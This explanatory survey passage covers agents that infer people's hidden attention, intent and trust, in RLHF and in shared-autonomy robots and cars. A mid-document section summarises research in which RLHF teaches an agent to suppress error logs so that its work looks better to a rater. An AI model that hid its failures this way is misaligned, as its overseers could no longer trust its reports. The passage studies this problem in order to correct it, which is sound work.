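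| Method | Steps per situation | Total squared distance from preferred setting |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues' method | 6.0 | 13.3 |
| Participants set the lamp themselves | 7.9 | 17.8 |
| I-SABL | 8.2 | 23.2 |
| Silence scored as zero | 14.7 | 40.5 |

The method even beat letting people choose the brightness directly. He and colleagues explain that participants tended to overshoot, for example by switching from very bright to very dark, and had to compare similar levels before settling.

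Neither result is evidence about inattention. In the lamp study, participants withheld feedback by pressing a button labeled "no feedback", so every press was a deliberate response from someone paying attention.

A person who gives no deliberate feedback may still react visibly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their pay. The participants did not know that the researchers wanted to use their reactions to train an agent. Six of the researchers then watched the recordings, with the game's objects disguised, and tried to rank three types of object by reward. Their average rank correlation with the truth was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only one was reliably better than chance. Facial reactions contain some information about reward,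 but it is hard to extract. For a robot that must interpret silence, any reaction might be more useful as a sign that the person saw what happened than as a measure of reward.

### Raters who have to answer

Developers also use feedback to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses or choose the better of two. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these judgements, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. Raters usually have to give a judgement even when they aren't paying attention, and the resulting label looks just like a careful rater's.

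The damage depends on how inattentive raters choose. Suppose careful raters prefer response A 80 percent of the time, and a fifth of all labels are coin flips. Response A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74 percent of comparisons, so the measured preference is weaker but still favours A. Now suppose careful raters prefer the shorter of two responses 60 percent of the time, but raters who skim choose it only 20 percent of the time because the longer one looks more thorough. If half the labels come from skimming, the shorter response wins 40 percent of comparisons, and training will favour the longer one. Collecting more labels from the same raters would increase confidence in the wrong preference.

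### Ratings that depend on an evolving state

A rater's state can also depend on the text itself. A confusing opening may frustrate a reader, who may then give a clear later paragraph a lower rating. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) represents this with a hidden internal state u. At each step, u depends on everything that has happened so far, including earlier internal states. The rater's satisfaction is r(s, u, a), where s is the text so far and a is the next piece of text. The learner never observes u or r, only feedback such as "good" or "bad" whose probability depends on r.

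A learner that ignores this history can fail no matter how much data it has. In one of their examples, an agent earns a point only if it takes action 2 until a certain situation appears and action 1 from then on. An agent that remembers whether the situation has appeared can always earn the point, but one that responds only to the current situation and time step earns at most 0.75 points on average.

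Treating every possible history as a separate situation would solve this, but with two situations and two actions there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps. Kausik and colleagues avoid part of this growth by noting that only the ratings depend on the whole history. The next situation depends just on the current one and the action, so the learner can estimate how situations change separately from how people rate them. They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over T attempts compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of one of their algorithms is at most proportional to

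(pS√(HA) + D) · √T

where S is the number of situations, A the number of actions, H the length of an attempt and p the number of points at which the rater gives feedback. D measures how varied the possible rating rules are. Since the total grows with √T, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero.

D can still be enormous. Kausik and colleagues illustrate this with a combination lock that sometimes clicks if every digit so far is correct. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, but someone who listens for the click can solve one digit at a time, with only ten options for each. The first algorithm can't exploit this because it learns the rating rule for each step separately. Kausik and colleagues prove that an algorithm can exploit it by linking its estimates from one step to the next. If feedback comes only at the end, no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth. Ratings of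 individual paragraphs or steps of a proof can therefore be far more useful than one overall rating.

These guarantees do not cover ordinary lapses of attention well. The general definition allows the rater's internal state to change at random, but the efficient algorithms require the recorded text and actions to determine it completely. Boredom caused by a long response could fit that assumption, but distraction caused by a phone call could not. The framework also treats the rater's satisfaction in each state as the reward to maximize. If tired raters are easier to please, their approval still counts in full, though a designer might prefer to discount it.

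### An audit that has yet to measure anything

Working conditions may also shift many raters' states in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for this. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. They report no measurements of raters or models. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who rank responses.

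In their mixture model, if a fraction f of labels comes from raters in the shifted state, and that state changes the probability of preferring a response by δ, the overall probability changes by fδ. With their illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response that would otherwise win 50 percent of comparisons wins 53 percent. A reward model that fits this rate perfectly gives the response a reward advantage of log(0.53 ÷ 0.47), or about 0.12.

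Training can enlarge this advantage. RLHF usually penalizes a language model for moving away from its starting behaviour, with a penalty strength λ. If training reaches the ideal optimum, it multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by exp(0.12 ÷ λ), or about 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also warn that raters who share an employer and working conditions may give correlated answers. If raters come in groups of 200 and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate but does not change it.

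The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one openly available language model, saved at successive stages of training, and measure how quickly and strongly the responses validate the user's feelings. It could show whether these measures are reliable and whether the pattern is strongest on prompts about distress. Because the versions also differ in their training data and objectives, the pilot could not show that raters' states caused the pattern. Testing that would require records of individual raters over time, or an experiment that varied their working conditions.

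### Raters who see only part of what happened

An attentive rater can be wrong for a different reason. Asking a distracted rater to concentrate will probably improve their labels, but concentrating harder on a log will not help if the agent has kept its errors out of it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this case with a rater whose state never changes. The rater sees observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about the sequence of events s behind them, and prefers whichever observations suggest the higher return G, the total reward:

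P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[E(G | o) − E(G | o′)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how consistently the rater chooses. The expectations use the rater's beliefs. Standard RLHF ignores those beliefs, so it rewards the agent for how good its work appears to the rater.

In one example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose installation succeeds half the time and is worth 6. A failure is worth −5 if the log shows it and −6 if the agent hides it, and not trying is worth 0. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average if errors are left visible and 0 if they are suppressed. But the log is empty both when the agent hides a failure and when it never tries. A rater who considers the two equally likely values an empty log at −3, so suppressing errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Training therefore favours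 hiding errors unless the rater believes an empty log has more than about an 83 percent chance of being a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent looks better to the rater than the best policy would and makes the rater overestimate its work more. Suspicion can cause the opposite problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a sceptical rater may assume that the agent did nothing, so the agent learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read. They call this overjustification, meaning that the agent reduces the rater's underestimation of its work but lowers the true return. Lang and colleagues prove that if observations contain no random noise and RLHF replaces a truly optimal policy with a suboptimal one, the new policy must have at least one of these two faults.

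### When knowing the rater's beliefs helps

A designer who knows what the rater believes can try to work backwards from the rater's feedback to the value of each possible outcome. In the installation example, the rater values an empty log at −3 and thinks it is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the designer also knows that no attempt is worth 0, a hidden failure must be worth −6, and a corrected reward model can penalize it accordingly.

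This doesn't always work, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the two rewards. If the rater thinks both cases are equally likely, a reward of 6 for each produces the same feedback as a reward of 2 without suppression and 10 with it. An agent trained on the second pair would hide its errors, even though the designer's model of the rater was correct. In general, Lang and colleagues prove that a known belief model determines the return, up to an irrelevant constant, only if no other possible reward function would lead the rater to expect the same return for every possible observation. When that condition holds, small enough errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred return.

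They tested the correction on four cases with simulated raters. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four, and accounting for the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three. In one of those three, the reward was still ambiguous in theory, and the researchers attribute the success to luck.

Specifying a probability for every possible sequence of events is unrealistic outside such small examples. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe beliefs by features, the higher-level properties that people care about. They cite an experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand and thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A designer who knew that the evaluators believed this could treat their praise as praise for grasping.

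Suppose a rater scores videos of parcel deliveries, giving 4 points when they believe the parcel arrived intact and 1 point when they believe it arrived damaged. Delivery is then worth 4 points and damage −3. If the rater gives 4 points to a delivery in which the parcel looked intact but was damaged, the designer can change that score to 1. But if the rater never believes a parcel is damaged in any of the videos, their scores contain no information about how much they mind damage.

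Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when feedback determines the true return. A model is complete if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of features the rater believes they have seen, as "damaged" is the difference between the two videos. The designer must know both the true features and the rater's beliefs about them, which is hard when the agent's work is too complex for people to evaluate. They therefore prove that a less exact model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and does not test this on real raters.

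## How does an agent turn an inferred human state into a policy?

A policy assigns an action to every belief the agent might have. The simplest policies use only a small part of the belief. Better ones use all of it and account for how each action would change it, which takes far more computation.

In the earlier delivery robot example, after a second of silence and then a steer towards A, the robot believes with probability 0.81 that the supervisor wants shelf A and with probability 0.83 that they are watching. Suppose the robot has now reached the junction. Taking the parcel to the right shelf is worth +1, and taking it to the wrong one is worth −1. The robot can also ask which shelf the supervisor wants, which subtracts 0.3 for time and annoyance. A watching supervisor always answers truthfully, and a distracted one never answers. For simplicity, assume the supervisor's intent and attention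 stay the same in the meantime.

### Acting on the most likely state

The policy that needs the least computation picks the most probable state and takes the action that would be best if that state were certain. The robot goes to A, which is worth 0.81 × 1 − 0.19 × 1 = 0.62 on average. It would also go to A if its belief in A were 0.51, when the trip is worth only 0.02. It would never ask, because it treats its best guess as certain and so has nothing to gain from an answer.

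Many shared-control systems help only once the probability of one goal passes a threshold. This avoids acting on weak guesses, but it can leave the person without help for most of the task. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, call this approach "predict-then-act". They tested it with people using a joystick to guide a robot arm holding a fork towards a bite of food. The system took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach its threshold, and it helped only 31 percent of the time.

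### Weighting action values by the belief

QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, uses the whole belief. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

where b(s) is the belief in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then acting perfectly with full knowledge of the state. The Q values come from a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP with nothing hidden, and they are much easier to compute than the solution to the POMDP itself.

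QMDP can help a person before their intent is clear. Suppose the robot is in the corridor that leads to both shelves, and the two intents are equally likely. Driving on has a high Q value under either intent, so QMDP drives on, whereas a robot with an 80 percent threshold would wait. In the feeding experiment, Javdani and colleagues' version turned the fork to the correct angle and moved it towards all the bites at once. Users said this early help was the most useful because it covered the slowest part of the task.

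The system treats the person's goal as fixed and updates its belief about that goal 50 times a second. It counts only the person's joystick movements as evidence, not the arm's resulting motion. Otherwise, the system would move the arm towards the goal it already rated most likely, then count that movement as further evidence for the same goal.

Javdani and colleagues found that people finished both joystick tasks faster and used the joystick less with QMDP than with predict-then-act. People preferred QMDP for feeding but had no significant preference in the simpler grasping task. In a gift-wrapping task shared with a robot, QMDP reduced idle time and collisions, but the results for total time were mixed. Predict-then-act could use a better motion planner once one goal was probable enough, which made up for some of its late start.

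### What an unanswered question is worth

At the junction, QMDP makes a mistake. It values going to A at 0.62, as before, but it values asking at 1 − 0.3 = 0.70 because it assumes that the robot will then know the state and go to the right shelf. The robot therefore asks.

But the person may not be watching. The robot's full belief is 0.726 for "wants A, watching", 0.104 for "wants B, watching", and 0.085 for each of the two distracted states. The question therefore gets an answer with probability 0.83, and the robot then earns 1. With probability 0.17 there is no answer, which shows that the person is distracted. The two distracted states are equally likely, so intent is now even, and a guess is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The true value of asking is

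0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0 − 0.3 = 0.53

This is less than 0.62, so the robot should go straight to A. The estimate of attention has reversed the decision.

The robot needs the joint belief to decide correctly whether to ask. If it stored separate estimates of intent and attention, its belief in A would stay at 0.81 after an unanswered question, and it would estimate the value of its next guess as 0.62. It would then estimate the value of asking as 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.62 − 0.3 = 0.64 and wrongly ask.

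QMDP never acts just to learn, so even the question it asks here isn't chosen for what the answer might reveal. QMDP assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the next action, whatever that action is, so it would value standing still as highly as asking if both carried the same penalty. If standing still carried a penalty of only 0.05, QMDP would value it at 0.95, choose it at every step, and never deliver the parcel.

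Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because someone using a joystick supplies information continuously, without the robot having to seek it. They also cite earlier findings that people get frustrated when a system treats them as an oracle to consult. Their argument is weaker for the delivery robot, whose supervisor is usually silent.

### Planning over beliefs

To value a question correctly, the agent has to plan with the beliefs it might have later. The best value V that it can get from belief b with t decisions left is

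Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [R(b, a) + γ · Σₒ P(o | b, a) · Vₜ₋₁(b′)]

Here R(b, a) is the immediate reward averaged over the belief, o is a possible observation, and b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. In the delivery example it is 1. The earlier calculation for asking has this form, with three possible observations ("A", "B" and no answer) and a best action after each.

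A fixed plan earns a certain amount in each hidden state, and its value for any belief is the weighted average of those amounts.

| Plan | A, watching | A, distracted | B, watching | B, distracted | Value after the steer | Value if all four states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Go to B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.62 | 0 |
| Ask, and go to A if there is no answer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

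The last column shows the robot's belief just after the first silence, before the steer. The person is less likely to be watching at that point than after the steer, but asking is the best plan here because the robot has no idea which shelf they want. A rule such as "ask only if the person is probably watching" would miss this.

An exact solver keeps a list of such rows and removes any that are never the best choice, but the list can grow quickly. Lauri and colleagues give the worst case as |A| · nᴼ rows, where |A| is the number of actions, n is the number of rows for a problem one step shorter, and O is the number of possible observations. With three actions and three observations, 3 rows become 81, then about 1.6 million. Lauri and colleagues consider exact methods suitable for problems with up to a few dozen states. Point-based solvers save work by keeping only the best row for each of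 a limited set of beliefs, preferably ones the agent is likely to reach.

Online solvers plan only from the current belief, by searching a tree of possible actions and responses. With three actions and three responses at each step, the tree has about 3.5 billion branches after ten steps. Modern solvers therefore simulate a random sample of futures, which requires only a program that can imitate the person and the task.

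Planning one step ahead isn't always enough, because an observation may be useful only when combined with a later one. In a standard example that Lauri and colleagues use, one of two doors hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for a penalty of 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 percent of the time. After one sound, opening the other door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two sounds from the same side, the agent can be 97 percent sure where the tiger is, and the expected value of opening the other door rises to about 6.7.

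Planning ahead can also justify an action that affects only the person's attention. Suppose sounding a chime reduces the robot's reward by 0.05 and gets a distracted person to look up 90 percent of the time. The chime doesn't deliver a parcel or reveal which shelf the person wants, but if the robot then asks, the chance of an answer rises from 0.83 to 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.9 = 0.98. Sounding the chime and then asking has an expected value of 0.98 − 0.35 = 0.63, slightly more than going straight to A.

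A designer can check how much inference could gain before building it. *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) did this for an autonomous car changing lanes on a freeway. It compared a planner that knew every driver's hidden intentions and aggressiveness with one that treated all drivers alike, and found a significant gap. The same comparison works for the delivery robot. If the robot always knew what the person wanted, it would earn 1 per parcel. If it knew only the starting probabilities, with the intents equally likely and an 80 percent chance that the person is watching, it would ask and earn 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Better inference could therefore add at most 0.5 per parcel.

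### Learning a policy from the belief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy through trial and error instead of planning. For the delivery robot, the policy's input could be the robot's position and the four probabilities in its belief, and the output could be one of its three actions. The belief already summarises the log, so the robot doesn't have to learn what to remember from it.

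In *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States*, Rodriguez, Parr and Koller describe learning from beliefs as promising for small problems but limited because the beliefs are hard to compute. An agent with a large model of the person would therefore have to use an approximate belief as its input.

Training the policy with real people is slow. At the junction, going to A earns only 0.09 more reward on average than asking, while the reward from a single attempt varies by up to 2. For just one belief, the robot would need about 430 attempts at each action for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The designer can use the human model to simulate these attempts instead. For each one, the designer draws a supervisor's intent and attention from the fitted probabilities, lets the policy act, and draws the supervisor's response from the model. The filter then updates the belief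 as it would with a real person. Millions of these trials take little compute, but the policy will learn to exploit any errors in the model.

Practising on real machinery can also be dangerous, as Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023) note about feller-bunchers, the large machines that cut and gather trees, in *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*. In their system, a neural network compresses the operator's recent actions, and how far they differ from a reference model's, into a few numbers that represent the operator's internal state. The policy takes these numbers as input instead of a belief over named states. Yousefi and colleagues report that the system coped particularly well with a noisy, uncooperative operator. However, it is harder to find out why the machine overrode someone, because nobody assigned the numbers a meaning such as "distracted".

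An agent can also skip the inference and give its policy the person's raw commands. According to Yousefi and colleagues, an earlier method by Reddy and colleagues (2018) could work either way, and it performed better when it inferred the person's goal first, though this took more computation.

### Probing a driver

An agent can also seek information deliberately. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, give the example of a driver who wants to change lanes and edges towards the next lane to see whether the car there makes room. They designed an autonomous car that plans such probes by maximizing

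H(b) − H(b′) + λ · r

Here H(b) = −Σ b(x) log b(x) is the entropy of the belief, which is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. The first two terms together give the uncertainty that the action removes. The last term, r, is the ordinary reward for driving well and avoiding collisions, weighted by λ.

The car predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would each respond to a planned manoeuvre, and how each response would change its estimate of whether the driver is attentive. It chooses the manoeuvre with the best expected result, starts it, and plans again at the next step. The prediction assumes that drivers choose the actions that best serve their own goals. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general model of these goals from people in a driving simulator, then made the distracted version by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions.

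This led the car to probe the other driver in three ways. On a highway, it edged into the driver's lane or braked slightly in front of them, and at an intersection, it inched forward. An attentive driver would probably react, while a distracted one might carry on. A passive version of the car only avoided collisions and observed what the driver did.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, paying attention to the road in some drives and playing a phone game in others. Averaged over the probing and passive versions of the car, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 when they were paying attention and 0.34 when they were playing. The probing car's estimates were more accurate in both cases, and all the differences were significant (p < 0.0001).

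Because the researchers caused the distraction themselves, the result partly supports calling the inferred state "attention", but they varied nothing else. The model could classify an attentive driver as distracted if that driver refused to give way, trusting the robot car to stop. The sample of eight people is also small, and the tiny p-values probably reflect the many moments recorded in each drive.

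The robot's choice also depends heavily on the weight λ. At the delivery robot's junction, asking would remove 1.11 bits of uncertainty on average. Going to A would remove none before the parcel arrives, but it earns 0.09 more reward. By this measure, the robot would ask unless λ were above about 12. Planning over beliefs avoids this problem by valuing information only for the reward it leads to. Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment, and they acknowledge that estimating a person's state isn't the end goal.

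### Challenging a confident belief

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, study a case where passive observation leads an autonomous car to a confident but wrong estimate of another driver's preferred speed. The driver would like to travel at 25 metres per second but is following the autonomous car, which is going at 20. However long the car observes, the driver behaves much like someone who prefers 20.

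Their car alternates between five seconds of observing and five seconds of probing. When probing, it chooses the actions expected to move its belief furthest from the current one, as measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(b, b′) = ½ Σ b log(b ÷ m) + ½ Σ b′ log(b′ ÷ m), where m = (b + b′) ÷ 2

This measure is zero if the two beliefs are the same. A fall from 90 percent certainty to 50 percent counts as progress under this measure but as a loss under entropy. The measure therefore suits an agent whose current confidence may be misplaced.

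In simulation, the probing car's best estimate of the driver's preferred speed after 50 seconds was 23.56 metres per second, and the passive car's was 19.86. The simulated driver used a standard car-following formula and never reacted badly to being probed. Wang and colleagues then have the car use its estimate to influence the driver, for example by slowing down in front of them so that they change lanes.

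### Learning when a probe is safe

Edging towards another car is much riskier when it is close. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, let demonstrations by a careful driver determine when to probe. Their car tries to find out whether the other driver is aggressive or conservative. It adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for each action:

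β · p(x, a) · E‖b′ − b‖₁

The last factor is the expected change in the belief, summed over the possible intentions, and β sets the weight given to learning. p(x, a) is high if the demonstrator often took action a in situation x. It starts at 1 percent, and after n demonstrations it is (0.05 + n) ÷ (5.05 + n), which gives 50 percent after five and 80 percent after twenty. A probe that the demonstrator never tried therefore gets almost no bonus, however informative it would be. This also discourages safe manoeuvres that never came up in the demonstrations.

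Ten people each drove 16 times in a simulator, half the time aggressively and half conservatively, while an experimenter carefully drove the "robot" car. The 160 recordings served as demonstrations and as data for a model of how people respond. The model predicted these responses poorly if it ignored what both cars had just done, but including their last two steps was enough.

The researchers then tested the method on simulated drivers that followed this model, with 200 runs in each of six scenarios. In the three scenarios where the cars started far apart or the robot car was slow, probing got the robot car to its goal sooner than a policy that didn't seek information, and fewer than 2 percent of runs included a near-miss, in which the cars were less than a second from colliding. In each of the other three, where the cars started close together and the robot car was fast, unguided probing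 caused significantly more near-misses than guided probing. At the intersection, the near-miss rate with unguided probing exceeded the 35 percent that an older study had found in real traffic.

Chen and colleagues also prove that guided probing is close to optimal at all but a limited number of steps. The proof requires a value of β that grows with the square of the number of situations, but in the simulations they used the value that worked best. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

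### Choosing the most informative question

Asking a question is usually safer than nudging a car, but the agent still has to decide what to ask. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, choose the question q with the greatest mutual information between the person's goal z and their answer y:

I(z; y | q) = Σ_z b(z) · Σ_y P(y | z, q) · log[P(y | z, q) ÷ P(y | q)]

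This equals the expected fall in entropy. A question scores zero if everyone would answer it in the same way, whatever they wanted.

In one simulation, a jointed arm had to touch two of four objects at once, so there were six possible goals. In each cycle, the system generated up to 64 possible movements, showed the simulated user the most informative one, and recorded whether the user was satisfied. It then updated its belief and moved the arm, weighting each object by the probability that it was a target. The arm succeeded in 73.4 percent of 576 episodes, compared with 97.9 percent when the controller knew the targets.

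The arm often succeeded even when the system had not worked out what the user wanted. With six joints, it succeeded in 78 percent of episodes, but the goal the system rated most probable was right in only 16.7 percent, the same as guessing among six goals. Touching the wrong objects carried no penalty, so a sprawling arm could succeed by touching extra ones. Paterson and colleagues did not include a controller that asked no questions, so it is unclear how much the questions helped.

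The simulated user also followed the response model that the system assumed, and answered instantly. In a typical successful episode with six joints, the user judged about 50 proposed movements for one and a half seconds of arm motion, which no person could do. The system also counts the absence of a complaint as satisfaction, so a distracted person would seem to approve of everything.

### The cost of probing people

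At the junction, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.83 − 0.62 = 0.21. This penalty represents the person's lost time and irritation, and a designer will often have to guess it. It probably rises with each further question, and people tired of being asked may stop answering. The robot would then wrongly classify them as distracted.

On the road, a probe such as edging into someone's lane is meant to find out whether they are watching, but it is fairly safe only if they are. In Sadigh and colleagues' study, when a driver didn't react, the collision term made the car return to its own lane, brake less, or back away from the intersection. By then, the car had already put a distracted driver at some risk. Drivers can also mind when nothing goes wrong. Chen and colleagues' participants said they felt unsafe when the robot car changed lanes very close to them, and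 Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether drivers would accept being probed.

A probe may also change the state it measures. All three driving methods assume that the driver's hidden state stays fixed during the encounter, but Sadigh and colleagues point out that a defensive driver might become more aggressive after a nudge. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) raises the same concern about conversation, since a vehicle that asks its driver questions, explains its manoeuvres and prepares them to take control helps to shape the behaviour from which it infers their state. An input-output HMM can include the effect of a question on attention, but a modeller can estimate that effect only from logs in which the vehicle sometimes asked one.

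## Do agents that track a hidden human state perform better in experiments?

A convincing test of a human model needs two groups of people. Researchers fit the model to logs from the first group, compute a policy from it, and test the policy on the second. The test also needs a strong baseline that doesn't track the hidden state, because an agent can beat a weak baseline for reasons unrelated to inferring that state.

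Most experiments that compare agents with and without a model of the person's hidden state model trust or mental workload, not intent or attention. They are still relevant because they use the same methods: an input-output HMM, a belief updated at each step of the interaction, and a POMDP policy. Trust is also easy to confuse with inattention, since either can lead a supervisor to leave the robot alone. The trust studies are weaker evidence about intent because intent can take many more values than "high" and "low".

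### A robot that decides when to ask for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had college students supervise a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. In each trial, the robot either tried to collect an object or asked the student to do it with a joystick. If the robot tried, the student could interrupt and take over. The robot succeeded in 97 percent of easy attempts and 75 percent of hard ones, in which an obstacle blocked the direct path. The team gained 3 points when the robot succeeded, lost 4 when it failed, gained 1 when it asked for help, and got nothing when the student interrupted.

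The researchers fitted a model with two hidden states, high and low trust, to logs from 33 students who each did 71 trials in which the robot asked for help at random.

| | If trust is high | If trust is low |
|---|---|---|
| Student lets the robot try, easy trial | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Student lets the robot try, hard trial | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Trust is high after a success, easy trial | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trust is high after a failure, easy trial | 0.29 | 0 |
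| Trust is high after a success, hard trial | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Trust is high after a failure or interruption, hard trial | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Trust is high after a request for help, hard trial | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Under the policy computed from this model, the robot never asks for help in easy trials. In hard trials, it asks unless its belief that trust is high exceeds 0.73.

Eighteen other students then did 40 trials with this trust-aware policy and 40 with a trust-agnostic policy that never asked for help. Half of the trials were hard, and the order of the two policies varied. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the trust-agnostic policy (p = 0.0007). Students also scored higher on a trust questionnaire after working with the trust-aware robot (50.7 against 44.9, p = 0.034).

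### How much of the gain came from tracking trust?

The threshold of 0.73 can be explained by comparing the average points from trying and asking. An uninterrupted hard attempt earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, it earns 1.25 × 0.94 = 1.18 when trust is high and 1.25 × 0.43 = 0.54 when trust is low. Asking always earns 1. If b is the robot's belief that trust is high, trying and asking are equally good when 0.54 + 0.64b = 1, so b is about 0.73. This calculation considers only the current trial and gives almost the same threshold as the policy, so building up trust for later trials seems to play little part in the policy.

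In the first experiment, students interrupted 18 percent of hard attempts, so trying earned 1.02 points on average and asking earned 1. Because of this small difference, the trust-agnostic robot never asked. The researchers did not test a robot that always asked in hard trials. Such a robot would also ignore trust, but by these estimates it would average about 76 points over 40 trials, 7 more than the baseline's median in the experiment. That would close nearly half of the 15-point gap.

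The gap is also larger than the model predicts. Under the fitted probabilities, a robot that never asks should average about 75 points, and a team whose trust stayed high would average only about 79. Chance may explain part of the difference, since turning one success into a failure changes the score by 7 points. Students may also have interrupted the robot that never asked more often than the model predicts.

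A further question is how much the robot inferred from the students' actions. The belief update printed in the paper is

b′ = P(high | high, outcome) · b + P(high | low, outcome) · (1 − b)

The printed update includes the transition probabilities of the usual filtering update but omits the likelihood of the student's action in each state. An interruption counts as a faulty outcome, just like a failure by the robot. Suppose the belief that trust is high is 0.8 and the student interrupts a hard attempt. The printed update gives 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.56. The full update would first account for the probability of an interruption, which is 0.57 when trust is low and 0.06 when it is high, and the belief would fall to 0.28.

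If the robot used the update as printed, its policy was close to a rule that needs no hidden state. In this example, each request for help in a hard trial after the interruption raises the belief a little. After four requests the belief passes 0.73, and the robot tries again. An engineer could write the rule directly as "after a failed or interrupted hard trial, ask for help in the next few hard ones", and it would be a much tougher baseline.

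### Is the hidden state trust?

Some of the fitted probabilities are very uncertain. The largest standard error is 0.56, for the probability that low trust recovers after a failure in an easy trial. The robot's success rate implies only about 37 such failures across all 33 students, and trust was probably high before most of them. Mangalindan and colleagues interpret the 0.13 in the table as a sign that asking for help can repair trust. But its standard error is 0.17, and the corresponding estimate after a failure is almost the same, at 0.12.

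The researchers also checked the state against the students' own trust ratings, which they had not used to fit the model. Students rated their trust from 0 to 10 each time the robot cleared a shelf. The median belief in high trust rose with the rating, which supports calling the state "trust". The fitted curve rises from 0.46 at a rating of 3 to 0.81 at 5, but only to 0.88 at 10. Nobody gave a rating below 3. The model can therefore distinguish low ratings from moderate ones, but can barely tell moderate trust from complete trust.

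The parameters may not carry over to other people and tasks either. The students had a 0.82 probability of starting with high trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fits a similar model to 16 people recruited online and reports a probability of 0.06. Those participants were older and had seen the robot fail several times during practice. The boundary between high and low trust may also differ between the two models, because each fit defines its own states.

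### Trust and distraction together

A supervisor with another job to do may leave a robot alone without trusting it. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied this with 11 students who supervised the same kind of robot while keeping a cursor on a moving ball. Their model has two continuous hidden variables, trust T and engagement in the tracking task G, which they treat as an indication of how much attention the robot gets. In hard trials, the probability that a student lets the robot try is

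1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7)])

With trust at 7, this probability is 87 percent when engagement is 8 and 67 percent when it is 5. A robot that modelled only trust would mistake some of the effect of engagement for the person's confidence in the robot's abilities.

Trust also changes much more slowly than engagement. Apart from the effects of new events, trust keeps 92 percent of its value from one trial to the next, so a difference in trust takes about eight trials to halve. Engagement keeps only 19 percent, so an estimate of attention needs new evidence in every trial. The tracking score provided that evidence in this experiment, but the delivery robot would have no such measure.

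The score is also an imperfect measure because taking over the robot leaves less time for tracking. Students' scores fell below the 75 percent target whenever they interrupted. The researchers report that a policy based on this model did better than the baseline for most participants in a second experiment.

### Starting with the safe objects

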